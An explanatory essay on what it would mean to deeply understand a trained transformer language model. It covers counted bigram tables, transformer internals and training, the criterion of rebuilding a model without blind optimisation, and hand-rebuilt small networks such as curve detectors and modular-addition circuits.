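# What counts as deep understanding of a trained transformer language model

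## What is a trained language model, and what about it is not understood?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. It generates text by using these probabilities to choose a word, adding that word to the text, and repeating the process. Almost all large language models in use today, including those behind chat assistants, are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and what it does depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. The weights and a few additional numbers make up the network's parameters, which are set by an automatic process called training. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, according to the standard textbook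 *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026).

Anyone who has a copy of such a model can print out all of its numbers, but the people who build these models say they do not know how the models work. A much smaller language model that nobody finds puzzling makes it easier to see what they mean.

### A language model filled in by counting

The simplest useful language model is a table with a row for each word and, in each row, the probabilities of the words that may follow it. Take a vocabulary of three words (I, am, Sam) and a text of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I am". The first two come from a teaching example in Jurafsky and Martin. To fill in the table, count how often each word follows each other word, with the start and end of a sentence as extra markers, and divide each count by the total for its row:

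$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{previous}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{previous, next})}{\text{count}(\text{previous})}$$

| Previous word | I | am | Sam | end of sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start of sentence | 2 (0.67) | 0 | 1 (0.33) | 0 |
| I | 0 | 3 (1.00) | 0 | 0 |
| am | 0 | 0 | 1 (0.33) | 2 (0.67) |
| Sam | 1 (0.50) | 0 | 0 | 1 (0.50) |

The word "am" occurs three times, once before "Sam" and twice at the end of a sentence, which gives the third row. Multiplying the entries along a sentence gives the sentence's probability. "I am Sam I am", which does not appear in the text, has a probability of 0.67 × 1 × 0.33 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.67, or about 0.07.

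There is nothing left to find out about this model. A reader can trace each number to the sentences that produced it, and can work out by hand which cells would change, and by how much, if somebody added "Sam am I" to the text. The model's failures are just as easy to explain. It can run on with "I am Sam I am Sam I am" because only the last word affects the next one.

Language models are usually scored by their loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next in a text. Lower is better, and a model that gave every actual word a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. The counted table has a loss of about 0.47 on the three sentences it was counted from. A table that spread its probability evenly over the four possible outcomes would have a loss of 1.39. No table of this shape can have a lower loss on this text than the counted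 table, because relative frequencies are the values that make the text most probable.

For real English, one word of context is far too little. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because of "keys", but the word just before it is "cabinet". One could add rows for longer contexts, but there would soon be more rows than any text could fill. Jurafsky and Martin use 9,332 sentences that people addressed to an old restaurant-information system in Berkeley. The sentences contain only 1,446 different words, yet a table of four-word contexts would need over 4 trillion rows. Most cells are zero even in the textbook's one-word table, which covers eight words chosen because they go together. The whole web would not be enough either, since people keep writing new sentences. In 2024 Liu and colleagues built a system that looks up contexts of any length in 5 trillion tokens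 of text, but it still has nothing to count for a context that never occurred there.

### One sentence inside a transformer

Suppose a transformer receives the words "So long and thanks for". Many readers will expect "all" next, because they know the title of Douglas Adams's novel. A table that predicts the next word from only the previous word could use only "for".

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. In English most tokens are whole words. The model looks up each token's row in its embedding matrix, and this row is a list of numbers that serves as the token's starting representation. The list had 512 numbers in the original transformer and can have tens of thousands in large models. The model also needs to encode each token's position in the sequence, and the simplest designs do this by adding a second list of numbers to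 the first. There are now five lists (vectors), and the one for "for" does not yet reflect any of the words before it.

The vectors now pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. A layer changes a vector only by adding something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name residual stream for the running total at each position, and treat it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron"; many authors write "feedforward layer"). Leaving out a rescaling step before each, one layer does this to the vector *x* at a given position:

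$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(x \text{ and the vectors before it}), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

Attention is the only operation in which one position can affect another. It consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. At the position of "for", a head multiplies the vector by one matrix of weights to get a query. It multiplies the vector at every position so far, "for" included, by two further matrices to get a key and a value for each. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by a constant, gives a score for that position. A function called softmax then turns the scores into proportions: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. In symbols, with *i* the current position, *j* any position up to it and *d* the length of the keys:

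$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{head}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

The head adds up the values in these proportions, and a last matrix, *W<sub>O</sub>*, converts the sum into a vector that can be added to the residual stream. If the proportion for "thanks" is 0.8, then most of what this head adds at "for" comes from the vector at "thanks". Elhage and colleagues describe this as moving information from one token's stream to another's, and point out that where the head takes information from is separate from what it takes. The query and key matrices determine which tokens it takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves.

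The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list (2,048 numbers from 512 in the original transformer), applies a simple function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. The numbers in this longer list are the neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents an existing interpretation in which each neuron measures how well the vector matches some pattern and adds a fixed vector of its own to the stream in proportion to the match. The design does not determine what the patterns are.

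After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "for" by an unembedding matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with only four candidates, scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

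Because the layers only add, we can split the final score for "all" into one term for each attention head, one for each MLP and one for the original embedding, if we treat the final rescaling as fixed. Elhage and colleagues also consider a model with no layers, which can at best approximate a one-word table like the one above. Large models also contain traces of such a table, such as the link from "Barack" to "Obama".

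A large transformer can use contexts of many thousands of tokens and give sensible probabilities for the next token even after a sentence that has never occurred before. To do this well, it has to learn a lot besides grammar. Jurafsky and Martin list sentences with the last word missing, such as "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". Arithmetic helps with the first and a fact about Virginia Woolf helps with the second, but in training both are just next tokens to predict.

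### Where the weights come from

Training begins with random weights, and the first predictions are worthless. The training program runs the model on a piece of text and computes the same loss as for the table. If the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and "all" was indeed the next token, the loss at that point is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82; at a probability of 0.08 it would have been about 2.5. The program then works out, for every weight *w*, how much the average loss *L* would rise or fall if that weight alone moved very slightly, and shifts all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it:

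$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

This procedure is called gradient descent, and η is the step size. Backpropagation makes it practical by finding the slopes for all the weights in one backward pass through the network. The program repeats the procedure over the whole training text. Later stages of training adjust the weights further to teach the model to follow instructions, match people's preferences and solve problems with checkable answers.

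Gradient descent would also work on the three-word table. Starting from even probabilities and a loss of 1.39, it would gradually approach a loss of 0.47 and the same numbers that counting gives. For a large transformer, nobody has found a method like counting that yields the whole model. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers have no idea how to choose a good set of values in advance, so they leave the choice to training.

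The slope for a weight shows which way to move it, but not what the weight is for. People choose the text, the layout of the network, the score and the step size, but nobody has to decide how the model should get from "So long and thanks for" to "all". OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states that "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". Emmanuel Ameisen, who studies the insides of models at the AI company Anthropic, said in an interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly that models are "almost grown".

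### Architecture, training and the trained model

A claim to understand language models can be about the architecture, the training procedure or the trained model, and these are easy to confuse. The architecture is the set of operations in the equations above. Engineers chose each operation and can state exactly what it computes. They also wrote the training procedure, including the step size. Why gradient descent finds such good weights is a hard theoretical question, but it is about training in general.

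The trained model is a particular set of numbers, together with whatever methods of prediction those numbers implement. This is the only part that the builders say they do not understand. Llama 3.1 had the same architecture before training as after, but before training it would have produced gibberish, so understanding the architecture is not enough to explain the fluent text.

Given a trained model's weights and enough time, a person could work out its next word by hand. But that person would only be running the model, and could finish the calculation without knowing why "all" scored higher than "the", or what would happen with a different prompt. Researchers can also record a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing a particular output. Quanta Magazine compares this data to a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron, but adds that it is still not an explanation.

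A trained transformer is hard to understand partly because most entries in its matrices have no meaning of their own, whereas each cell of the counted table does. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would change all those weights but leave the model's behavior exactly the same. A single neuron inside an MLP is more likely to mean something, because the network applies a function to each neuron separately, which rules out this kind of rotation. This isn't guaranteed, though, and under the superposition hypothesis a network stores more properties than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions.

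Researchers have located where a model stores certain facts by overwriting activations and observing how the output changes. But Quanta Magazine reports that researchers can sometimes change what a model produces about a fact by altering a different part from the one that appears to store it. In other cases, researchers switched off one component and other components then performed its function.

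Mechanistic interpretability is research that studies a network's internals to try to work out the algorithms it has learned. In this field, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. Tools such as sparse autoencoders search for these directions automatically. A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out one identifiable computation.

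Ameisen's interview contains an example of both a feature and a circuit. His team asked Anthropic's model Claude about Michael Jordan and about an invented Michael Batkin. By default, one group of neurons pushes the model towards answering that it does not know the person. A famous name activates other neurons, which suppress the first group, and the model answers the question. When the researchers forced the "famous" neurons on for a name that was not famous, the model made up an answer. Fame is the feature, and the suppression of the default answer is a small circuit. For this one behaviour, the researchers could predict what a change inside the model would do, as anyone can for the counted table.

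Such results cover a small part of what a large model does. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues reverse-engineered transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and wrote that full reverse engineering of large models remained a very long way off. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) still began from the premise that "we still understand very little about how they work".

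## What does it mean to ask that we could build the model without training it?

A person who understood the counted table could write out an identical one from the same three sentences. Some researchers would judge our understanding of large language models in the same way. The construction criterion is the claim that we deeply understand a trained model only if we could build an equivalent model without blind optimisation. Blind optimisation means adjusting a model's numbers step by step to improve a score, without anyone specifying or knowing the resulting mechanism. Gradient descent on a large transformer is the usual case.

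People who have made versions of this claim left most of its terms imprecise, and they did not all mean the same thing.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that understanding something is tied to making it is much older than neural networks. In *On the Most Ancient Wisdom of the Italians* (1710), the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico argued that "the true" and "the made" are interchangeable, so people can fully know only what they have made. The sentence "What I cannot create, I do not understand" was on the physicist Richard Feynman's blackboard at Caltech when he died in 1988. Trained networks are an awkward case for Vico's claim, because people did make them, in a sense, but still do not know how they work.

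*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) was written for neuroscientists. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they understood how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. They wondered whether somebody might find an "intermediate language" for describing what such a network does. A useful one would let people write code that constructs a powerful network for recognising images or playing Go, without any learning procedure.

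Lillicrap and Kording used tic-tac-toe to illustrate what such a description might look like. There are 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play without ever losing, and anyone who has the rules can write the program. They knew of no compact way to evaluate a position in Go. They doubted that compact descriptions of most trained networks exist, and recommended studying how networks learn instead. So they treat being able to build the network as a way to recognise a good description, not as a definition of understanding.

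A blunter version appeared in a 2023 argument on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the risks of AI. One participant complained that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of those risks, kept saying that nobody has any idea what goes on inside AI systems, although researchers had published partial analyses. Another answered that we still have approximately zero idea how large networks do what they do, because nobody could code by hand the algorithms they have learned. The reply was that someone can know a great deal about a video game without being able to make it. That is a fair objection to "zero idea", but the criterion allows for such partial knowledge because it concerns only deep understanding.

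Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher then at Apollo Research, turned the idea into a practical test in Segerie and Bushnaq's *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability* (2023), the transcript of a public debate. He expected people to look inside language models one day and find algorithms for processing language that nobody had thought of, just as people once did not know the fast Fourier transform, a quick method for splitting a signal into its frequencies. They would know they had understood these algorithms because they could then write a decent language model in Python without training it. Bushnaq also argued that programmers in 2005 knew how to store data in a database but could not write a program that talked, so GPT-3 must contain algorithms that nobody knows how to write, or people could have written GPT-3 themselves.

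Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, later compared himself to a 17th-century scholar who sees a Toyota Corolla. The scholar has no idea how anything could move like that, so he first needs a basic account of the combustion engine. A list of every plate and cable would not help him much. For OpenAI's GPT-4, Bushnaq wants "a sketch of Python code I could write myself" that would be able to talk, without using a numeric optimiser to produce it.

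People do understand Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, this well. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, its engineers could have fully explained what each of its many numbers meant and predicted with some confidence what would happen if they changed it. They would not have put in a part without knowing what it did.

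### Equivalent in what respect?

The outputs are the easiest thing to compare. Let *p*(*t* | *x*) be the probability that the original model gives to token *t* after the context *x*, and *q*(*t* | *x*) the probability that the rebuilt model gives to it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far *q* is from *p* in one context. Averaging it over contexts from some distribution *D* gives a single figure for the pair of models:

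$$\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t} p(t \mid x)\,\ln \frac{p(t \mid x)}{q(t \mid x)}\right]$$

The average is zero only if the models agree on every context that *D* can produce. After "So long and thanks for", the four candidates have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A rebuilt model that gave each of them 0.25 would have a divergence of about 0.17. A model that swapped the probabilities of "all" and "the" would have a divergence of about 0.03, even though it would favour a different word. A small average can therefore hide differences that matter to somebody. The average also depends on *D*, so a program might match a large model closely on questions about restaurants and be useless for continuing a novel.

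Equal loss is a weaker requirement than matching predictions. Two models can have the same average loss on a text when one is better at the French passages and the other at the computer code. On text that the original model generated, the rebuilt model's extra loss would on average equal the KL divergence. On text that people wrote, the two measures can differ, and the rebuilt model could even have a lower loss than the original while making quite different predictions.

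Neither figure shows directly how much of the original the builder has captured. Bushnaq points out, in a discussion of sparse autoencoders, that going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 is a lot worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0. One contributor to the same discussion argued that an equal KL divergence probably means far more damage in GPT-4 than in the older and weaker GPT-2, because 5% of GPT-4's circuits might be enough to get the most common predictions roughly right. Bushnaq's best suggestion is to convert loss into training computation. If *C*(*L*) is the amount of computation it takes to train a model to a loss of *L*, the score is

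$$\frac{C(L_{\text{rebuilt}})}{C(L_{\text{original}})}$$

A score of 0.1 means the rebuilt model predicts text as well as a model trained with a tenth of the original's computation. The drawback, as another contributor noted, is that the right curve for *C* is usually hard to find.

Two models can also produce the same outputs in different ways. Given "The square root of 4 is", a program could call Python's built-in square-root function and assign "2" the same probability as the transformer does. This wouldn't explain how the transformer arrives at "2", which it may have memorised. For the program to use the same algorithm, its intermediate steps would have to correspond to activations inside the transformer, so that changing a step has the same effect as changing the matching activations.

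In his debate with Segerie, Bushnaq described this closer kind of match as an account equivalent to the network's low-level behaviour, but simpler. He compared the job to working out which programs are running on a laptop from a record of its transistors. Asking whether a given transistor belongs to the web browser would not help. One would first need a general way of translating transistor activity back into program code. The browser and the operating system would then separate into pieces that a person could read one at a time.

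Under the loosest kind of equivalence, the program we build only has to match the model's ability, so any program that talks well would count, however it works. Building one would show how a machine can talk, but we might not learn much about GPT-4 from it. Similarly, an engineer who built an electric car would know one way to make a car move but could still know nothing about combustion. This standard is also very easy to meet unless it specifies how well the program must talk. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA held conversations in 1966, largely by rearranging what its users typed.

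### Which procedures are blind?

The 0.67 in the first row of the counted table came from the text, and nobody chose it. Counting is still not blind, because the formula determines in advance what each cell means and which sentences can affect it. Reaching an optimum does not make a procedure blind, since counting reaches one too. Working in small steps does not either, since anyone could say beforehand where gradient descent on the same table would end up, and why.

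Solving an equation is sometimes just as transparent. Suppose that a builder wants a matrix *W* that turns certain input vectors, the rows of *X*, into output vectors that she has chosen, the rows of *Y*. Provided that *X*<sup>T</sup>*X* has an inverse, the matrix with the smallest squared error is

$$W = (X^{\mathsf T}X)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}Y$$

The entries of *W* may look as meaningless as any trained weights, but the builder knows what the matrix is for because she chose *Y*. If she had instead filled *Y* with activations recorded from the trained model, the algebra would be the same, but she would have learned nothing about what those outputs do.

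Automated search is harder to classify. A computer could try millions of small programs and keep the one that predicts text best. If nobody knows how the winning program works, the search was blind, even though it used no gradients. But the program might be short enough to read, and a programmer who saw why it worked could then write it again without the search. The criterion concerns what a person could build now, whether she got the idea from a search, a textbook or the inside of a trained network. If the source mattered, mechanistic interpretability could never satisfy the criterion, because the field learns from trained networks.

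Training can also fill in the details of an existing design. A builder might specify that one attention head finds the last place where the current word occurred and another copies the word that followed it, then use gradient descent to find matrices that do this. Bushnaq's wording excludes this method because he wants no optimiser between himself and the program. The definition of blind optimisation does not exclude it if the builder really specified the mechanism. The builder is then like a programmer who uses a compiler and does not choose the machine instructions.

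A design such as "the middle layers handle grammar", however, would leave nearly all the work to the optimiser. One way to test whether a specification is detailed enough is to ask whether all weights that fit it would perform about as well. If they would, the optimiser added nothing the builder needed to know, but if most would fail, the model depends on something missing from the specification.

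Another AI system might write the program. In the debate, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie thought it would be easier to write a system from scratch with the help of language models than to reverse-engineer GPT-4. Bushnaq answered that the models of 2023 could not write an algorithm as good as GPT-3 any more than people could, though he expected smarter ones to manage it eventually. Such an AI system might satisfy the criterion, but a person who could not follow its code would not.

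### Copies and lookup tables

Copying the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B into a new file produces a perfect equivalent of the model. The copy involves no optimisation, has zero KL divergence from the original, and runs the same algorithm. The criterion is useless unless it excludes such copies. Forbidding identical files is not enough, because one could still rotate the residual stream, which changes the weights but preserves the behaviour, or type the weights into a Python program as constants. Bushnaq makes a similar remark about methods that re-describe a network's activations, which can achieve perfect reconstruction by using the network's own coordinates, though this explains nothing.

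A limit on length would rule out most copies. No program of a few thousand lines can contain GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, and Lillicrap and Kording consider compactness necessary for meaningful understanding. But a short program cannot contain many facts either. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often carried by clowns, and are red in a famous song. Bushnaq's example is the name of Tom Cruise's mother, which cannot be derived from principles of language or reasoning. A model that produces her name must have stored it, and any rebuilt model would have to store it too.

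Bushnaq would let the builder look up the facts a model stores. He considers the parts that store them "just a database", which one can set aside to study how the model selects what to retrieve and when. He distinguishes this general mechanism from the stored content and thinks the mechanism is the difficult part.

Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction in a prediction market question, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern*. Researchers had edited a language model called GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. AI programmers of earlier decades could have stored that location in a database. But the edited model could also give directions to the tower from Berlin, and the researchers had not found out how it did so. Someone building an equivalent model could take the location from a table but would have to write the part that gives directions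 themselves. The market question sets a different test, which is whether anyone will find a pattern inside a language model that AI and cognitive science did not know about in 2006, and finding one would not require building anything.

If the builder could use any table, she could still copy the model, because a table with a row for every possible context would be the model in another form. A reasonable rule is that she must be able to say what each entry means and where she got it, whether from word counts in a text, an encyclopedia or a fact she identified inside the model. She must also write the code that decides when to consult the table.

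Even with this rule, the boundary between mechanism and content is not sharp. The phrase "So long and thanks for all" looks like stored content. A large model may also hold millions of looser associations between words that are neither clearly facts nor clearly rules. Segerie made this point about chess. Good players memorise how to play certain endgames, so what looks like a strategy may have no short description.

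### Strong, middle and weak versions

| Version | What the rebuilt model must match | Tables | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | This particular model's outputs and algorithm, mistakes included | Same content as the model, with a stated meaning for each entry | None |
| Middle | The model's outputs to a stated tolerance, and its general mechanism | Content from any stated source | Only to fill in a specified design |
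| Weak | The same kind of ability, at a stated level | Content from any stated source | Only to fill in a specified design |

The counted table meets the strong version, since anyone can recompute every cell. The strong version is extremely demanding for a large model, because the builder would have to reproduce the falsehoods the model has learned as well as the truths. The middle version lets her replace the model's facts with better ones, as long as the outputs stay close enough and the program retrieves and combines facts as the model does. People who had never looked inside a language model could in principle meet the weak version by inventing their own way to make a machine talk as well as the model does.

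Anyone who could meet the strong version could meet the other two, so anyone who fails to meet the weak version fails to meet all three. Lillicrap and Kording come closest to the weak version, because they write about constructing powerful networks without requiring them to work like existing ones. The LessWrong commenter asked for the algorithms that the models actually learned, which is at least the middle version. Bushnaq moves between versions, since his Python program only has to do a decent job, but the description he hopes to derive it from is equivalent to the network in detail.

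### Replies to Bushnaq

Some people who replied to Bushnaq's post about the Corolla doubted that such a sketch exists. One thought that language models might not have "key internal gears". They guessed that something close to what Bushnaq wanted exists but would be disappointing, and that an illuminating description, if there is one, might be tremendously complex. Another suspected that every transformer is a vast pile of heuristics, with an elegant algorithm only where the task has one, as modular arithmetic does. In that case, someone could meet the middle version and still feel they had understood little.

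In the debate, Bushnaq had explained why he expected more. A polynomial with 175 billion coefficients fitted to internet text would do terribly on new text, because it would be little more than a lookup table. GPT-3 has as many parameters but copes well with new text, so he inferred that its algorithm has a description much shorter than its weights. He called it an additional "leap of faith" to expect this description to also look like a program that can be run step by step. Segerie replied that even if a short description exists, it doesn't follow that people could understand it.

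Other replies asked for less. One person agreed with the spirit of the post but thought it might be enough to know the principles by which GPT-4 talks, without being able to write a talking machine from scratch. If they had to build something, they might build a machine that talks in a toy language, since GPT-4's full ability seemed to have too much structure for anyone to construct from first principles. This would change the criterion considerably, because building the toy machine would show that the builder knows a mechanism, but she would need separate evidence that GPT-4 uses it.

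Another proposal was to keep real English but choose a much smaller model. The TinyStories models are transformers that write simple children's stories and have only millions of parameters. In a story by a one-layer model with 21 million parameters, a boy called Caleb is eating an onion in the garden when "Caleb appeared with a magical lake". A two-layer model managed a mostly coherent story about a lazy bear and a kind bird. One participant first thought that simple rules and a lot of memorisation could match such models, but after a morning reading their output decided that fully understanding one would be a decent research project. Another expected an automatic translation of a TinyStories model into ordinary code to run to tens or hundreds of megabytes of "spaghetti".

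One reply to the comparison with the car was that a frame-by-frame description of the Corolla would eventually convince the scholar that it can move, if he already knew that two pieces of metal brought close together can make a spark and that petrol ignites and expands. On this view, everyone already knows the building blocks of neural networks, which are arithmetic operations, and only has to fit the explanation into their head. But a person who works out a transformer's next word by hand has such a frame-by-frame description, and could not write another transformer from it.

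In the most practical response, one person asked how much performance the program could lose, on how wide a range of GPT-4's abilities, and how many lines of Python it could have. Bushnaq's post sets no such limits. The same person was highly sceptical that anyone today could write a comprehensible sketch of reasonable length, and asked how hopeful Bushnaq would be of writing one for a smart human's brain. A complete test might require a program of at most 10,000 lines, with tables filled by counting and from an encyclopedia, to have an average KL divergence from GPT-2 below 0.1 on a named collection of web pages. These numbers are arbitrary, but a test needs some limit on each, and on the tables. Otherwise a program could pass by storing GPT-2's weights in its tables, or ELIZA could pass however much its output differed from GPT-2's.

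## Which small trained networks have people rebuilt by hand?

People have come much closer to meeting the criterion with networks that do one small task than with anything like GPT-2. In the best cases, they can write down weights, or a few lines of code, that do what a trained network does in roughly the same way.

### Curve detectors in a vision network

An early attempt involved InceptionV1, a 2014 network that recognises objects in photographs. Ten neurons in one of its early layers respond to curves, each at a different orientation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how the network builds these curve detectors. Simple edge filters feed neurons that respond to faint lines. Those feed neurons that respond to clear lines and slight curves, which feed the curve detectors. One of the researchers, Chris Olah, then wrote a small Python program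 that filled in the weights of an artificial version of this circuit.

According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the circuit has around 50,000 parameters, and the weights for the artificial version were set without looking at the original network. Most of the neurons are rotated copies of one another, so understanding one is enough to understand the rest. Shah estimates that this cuts the amount to understand about fifty-fold.

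The hand-made neurons respond much like the natural ones to computer-drawn curves of many sizes and orientations. They handle colours and textures, which are common in real photographs, less well than the originals do. The rebuilt part is also a small fraction of InceptionV1. Nobody hand-wrote the later layers, which combine curves and other shapes to identify what is in the picture.

### How a transformer adds on a circle

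The most thoroughly studied case is modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. The network soon memorised these but got most of the others wrong. It started to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump in accuracy that researchers call grokking.

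One line of Python, `(a + b) % 113`, does this task, so the weak version of the criterion is trivial to meet here. Working out how the transformer does it is harder. The transformer converts each number into an angle and adds the angles, which is a completely different method from the Python line.

With *p* for the number at which the sums wrap around and *k* for a whole number called the frequency, the angle for *a* is *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. The embedding stores the cosine and sine of this angle. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

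$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

The final matrices give each candidate answer *c* a score:

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc$$

This is largest, at 1, when *c* is the right answer.

Take 3 + 4 with numbers that wrap around at 5, so that the answer is 2. At frequency 1, each number is worth 72 degrees. The number 3 has a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of −0.59, and the number 4 has a cosine of 0.31 and a sine of −0.95. The identities give a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59 for the sum, which are the values for 144 degrees, or the number 2. At frequency 2, each number is worth 144 degrees, and the same steps give a second set of scores:

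| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score at frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The two waves peak together only at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. This cancellation matters more with 113 numbers, because at any single frequency some wrong answer scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they all had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and an answer one too high would score about −2.

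Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the network with formulas. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP, 433 closely followed a simple expression in sines and cosines of one frequency. Replacing these neurons' activations with the expressions raised the loss by only 3% and changed no answers. When the researchers kept only the parts of the neurons' activity that the algorithm uses, the loss fell by 77%, so the discarded activity was mostly noise. Removing the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the sum raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

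This is strong evidence about the algorithm, but the researchers did not rebuild the network. They made their substitutions inside the trained model, left the other 79 neurons unchanged in the first test, and took the five frequencies and their strengths from the trained weights. The algorithm would also work with other frequencies, so nobody could have predicted these five from the algorithm alone.

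### Writing the weights down

A complete set of weights for the same task does exist, though for a simpler kind of network. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, used an MLP with no attention and one layer of neurons, each of which squares its input. Given the numbers *n* and *m*, neuron *k* computes

$$z_k = \left[\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}n + \varphi_k\right) + \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}m + \psi_k\right)\right]^2$$

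and the score for the answer *q* is

$$\sum_k \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}q + \varphi_k + \psi_k\right) z_k$$

The shifts φ and ψ are random. Squaring the bracket multiplies the two cosines together, and the product of two cosines contains the cosine of their summed angles. After the second layer, one of the terms is a multiple of cos(2π*k*(*n* + *m* − *q*)/*p*). This term doesn't contain the shifts, so every neuron contributes the same positive amount at the right answer. All the other terms still contain random shifts, and they cancel over many neurons.

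A network of this kind with 500 neurons, for sums that wrap around at 97, would have 145,500 weights, all given by two short formulas, and the builder can say what each weight is for. When Gromov trained the same network by gradient descent, he found waves with nearly the same relation between their shifts. The trained version reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons because the optimiser could adjust the shifts to cancel the unwanted terms better than random shifts do. This comes close to the middle version of the criterion. The strong version would also require the adjusted shifts, which no formula gives.

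The method also covers other sums, such as *n*² + *m*². *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends it to sums of several numbers. The paper reports that a network trained to add four numbers learned weights qualitatively similar to those given by the formula.

Gromov had no formula for multiplication, although his networks learned it. Later researchers found one for MLPs, but it needed every frequency at once, which made multiplication look like a different and messier problem. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), it looked messy because a transformer that multiplies had been analysed using the wrong waves. The transformer turns multiplication into addition by using exponents. With numbers that wrap around at 5, for example, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3 and then repeat, so 3 is the third power of 2 and 4 is the second. To multiply 3 by 4, add the exponents to get 5. Exponents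 wrap around at 4, so this becomes 1, and the first power of 2 is 2, which is also what 12 becomes when it wraps around at 5. In terms of these exponents, the transformer's embedding again contains only a few frequencies. The same relabelling would turn Gromov's formula for sums into one for products, with a separate rule for zero.

### The same sums by another method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small transformers don't all add the way Nanda and colleagues described. They trained networks on sums that wrap around at 59. A standard one-layer transformer used the method above, which they call the Clock. A version whose attention always gave every position equal weight also put the numbers on circles, but then used them in a different way, which they call the Pizza.

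The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, as does the midpoint of 1 and 5, though the second is closer to the centre. The midpoint of 9 and 9 is at 9, opposite 3. All these pairs add up to 6 on a twelve-hour clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 3 and 9. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. It can do this with absolute values, which MLPs compute easily, whereas the Clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs and uses attention to do so.

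The scores show which algorithm a network is using:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos w(a+b-c) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos \tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

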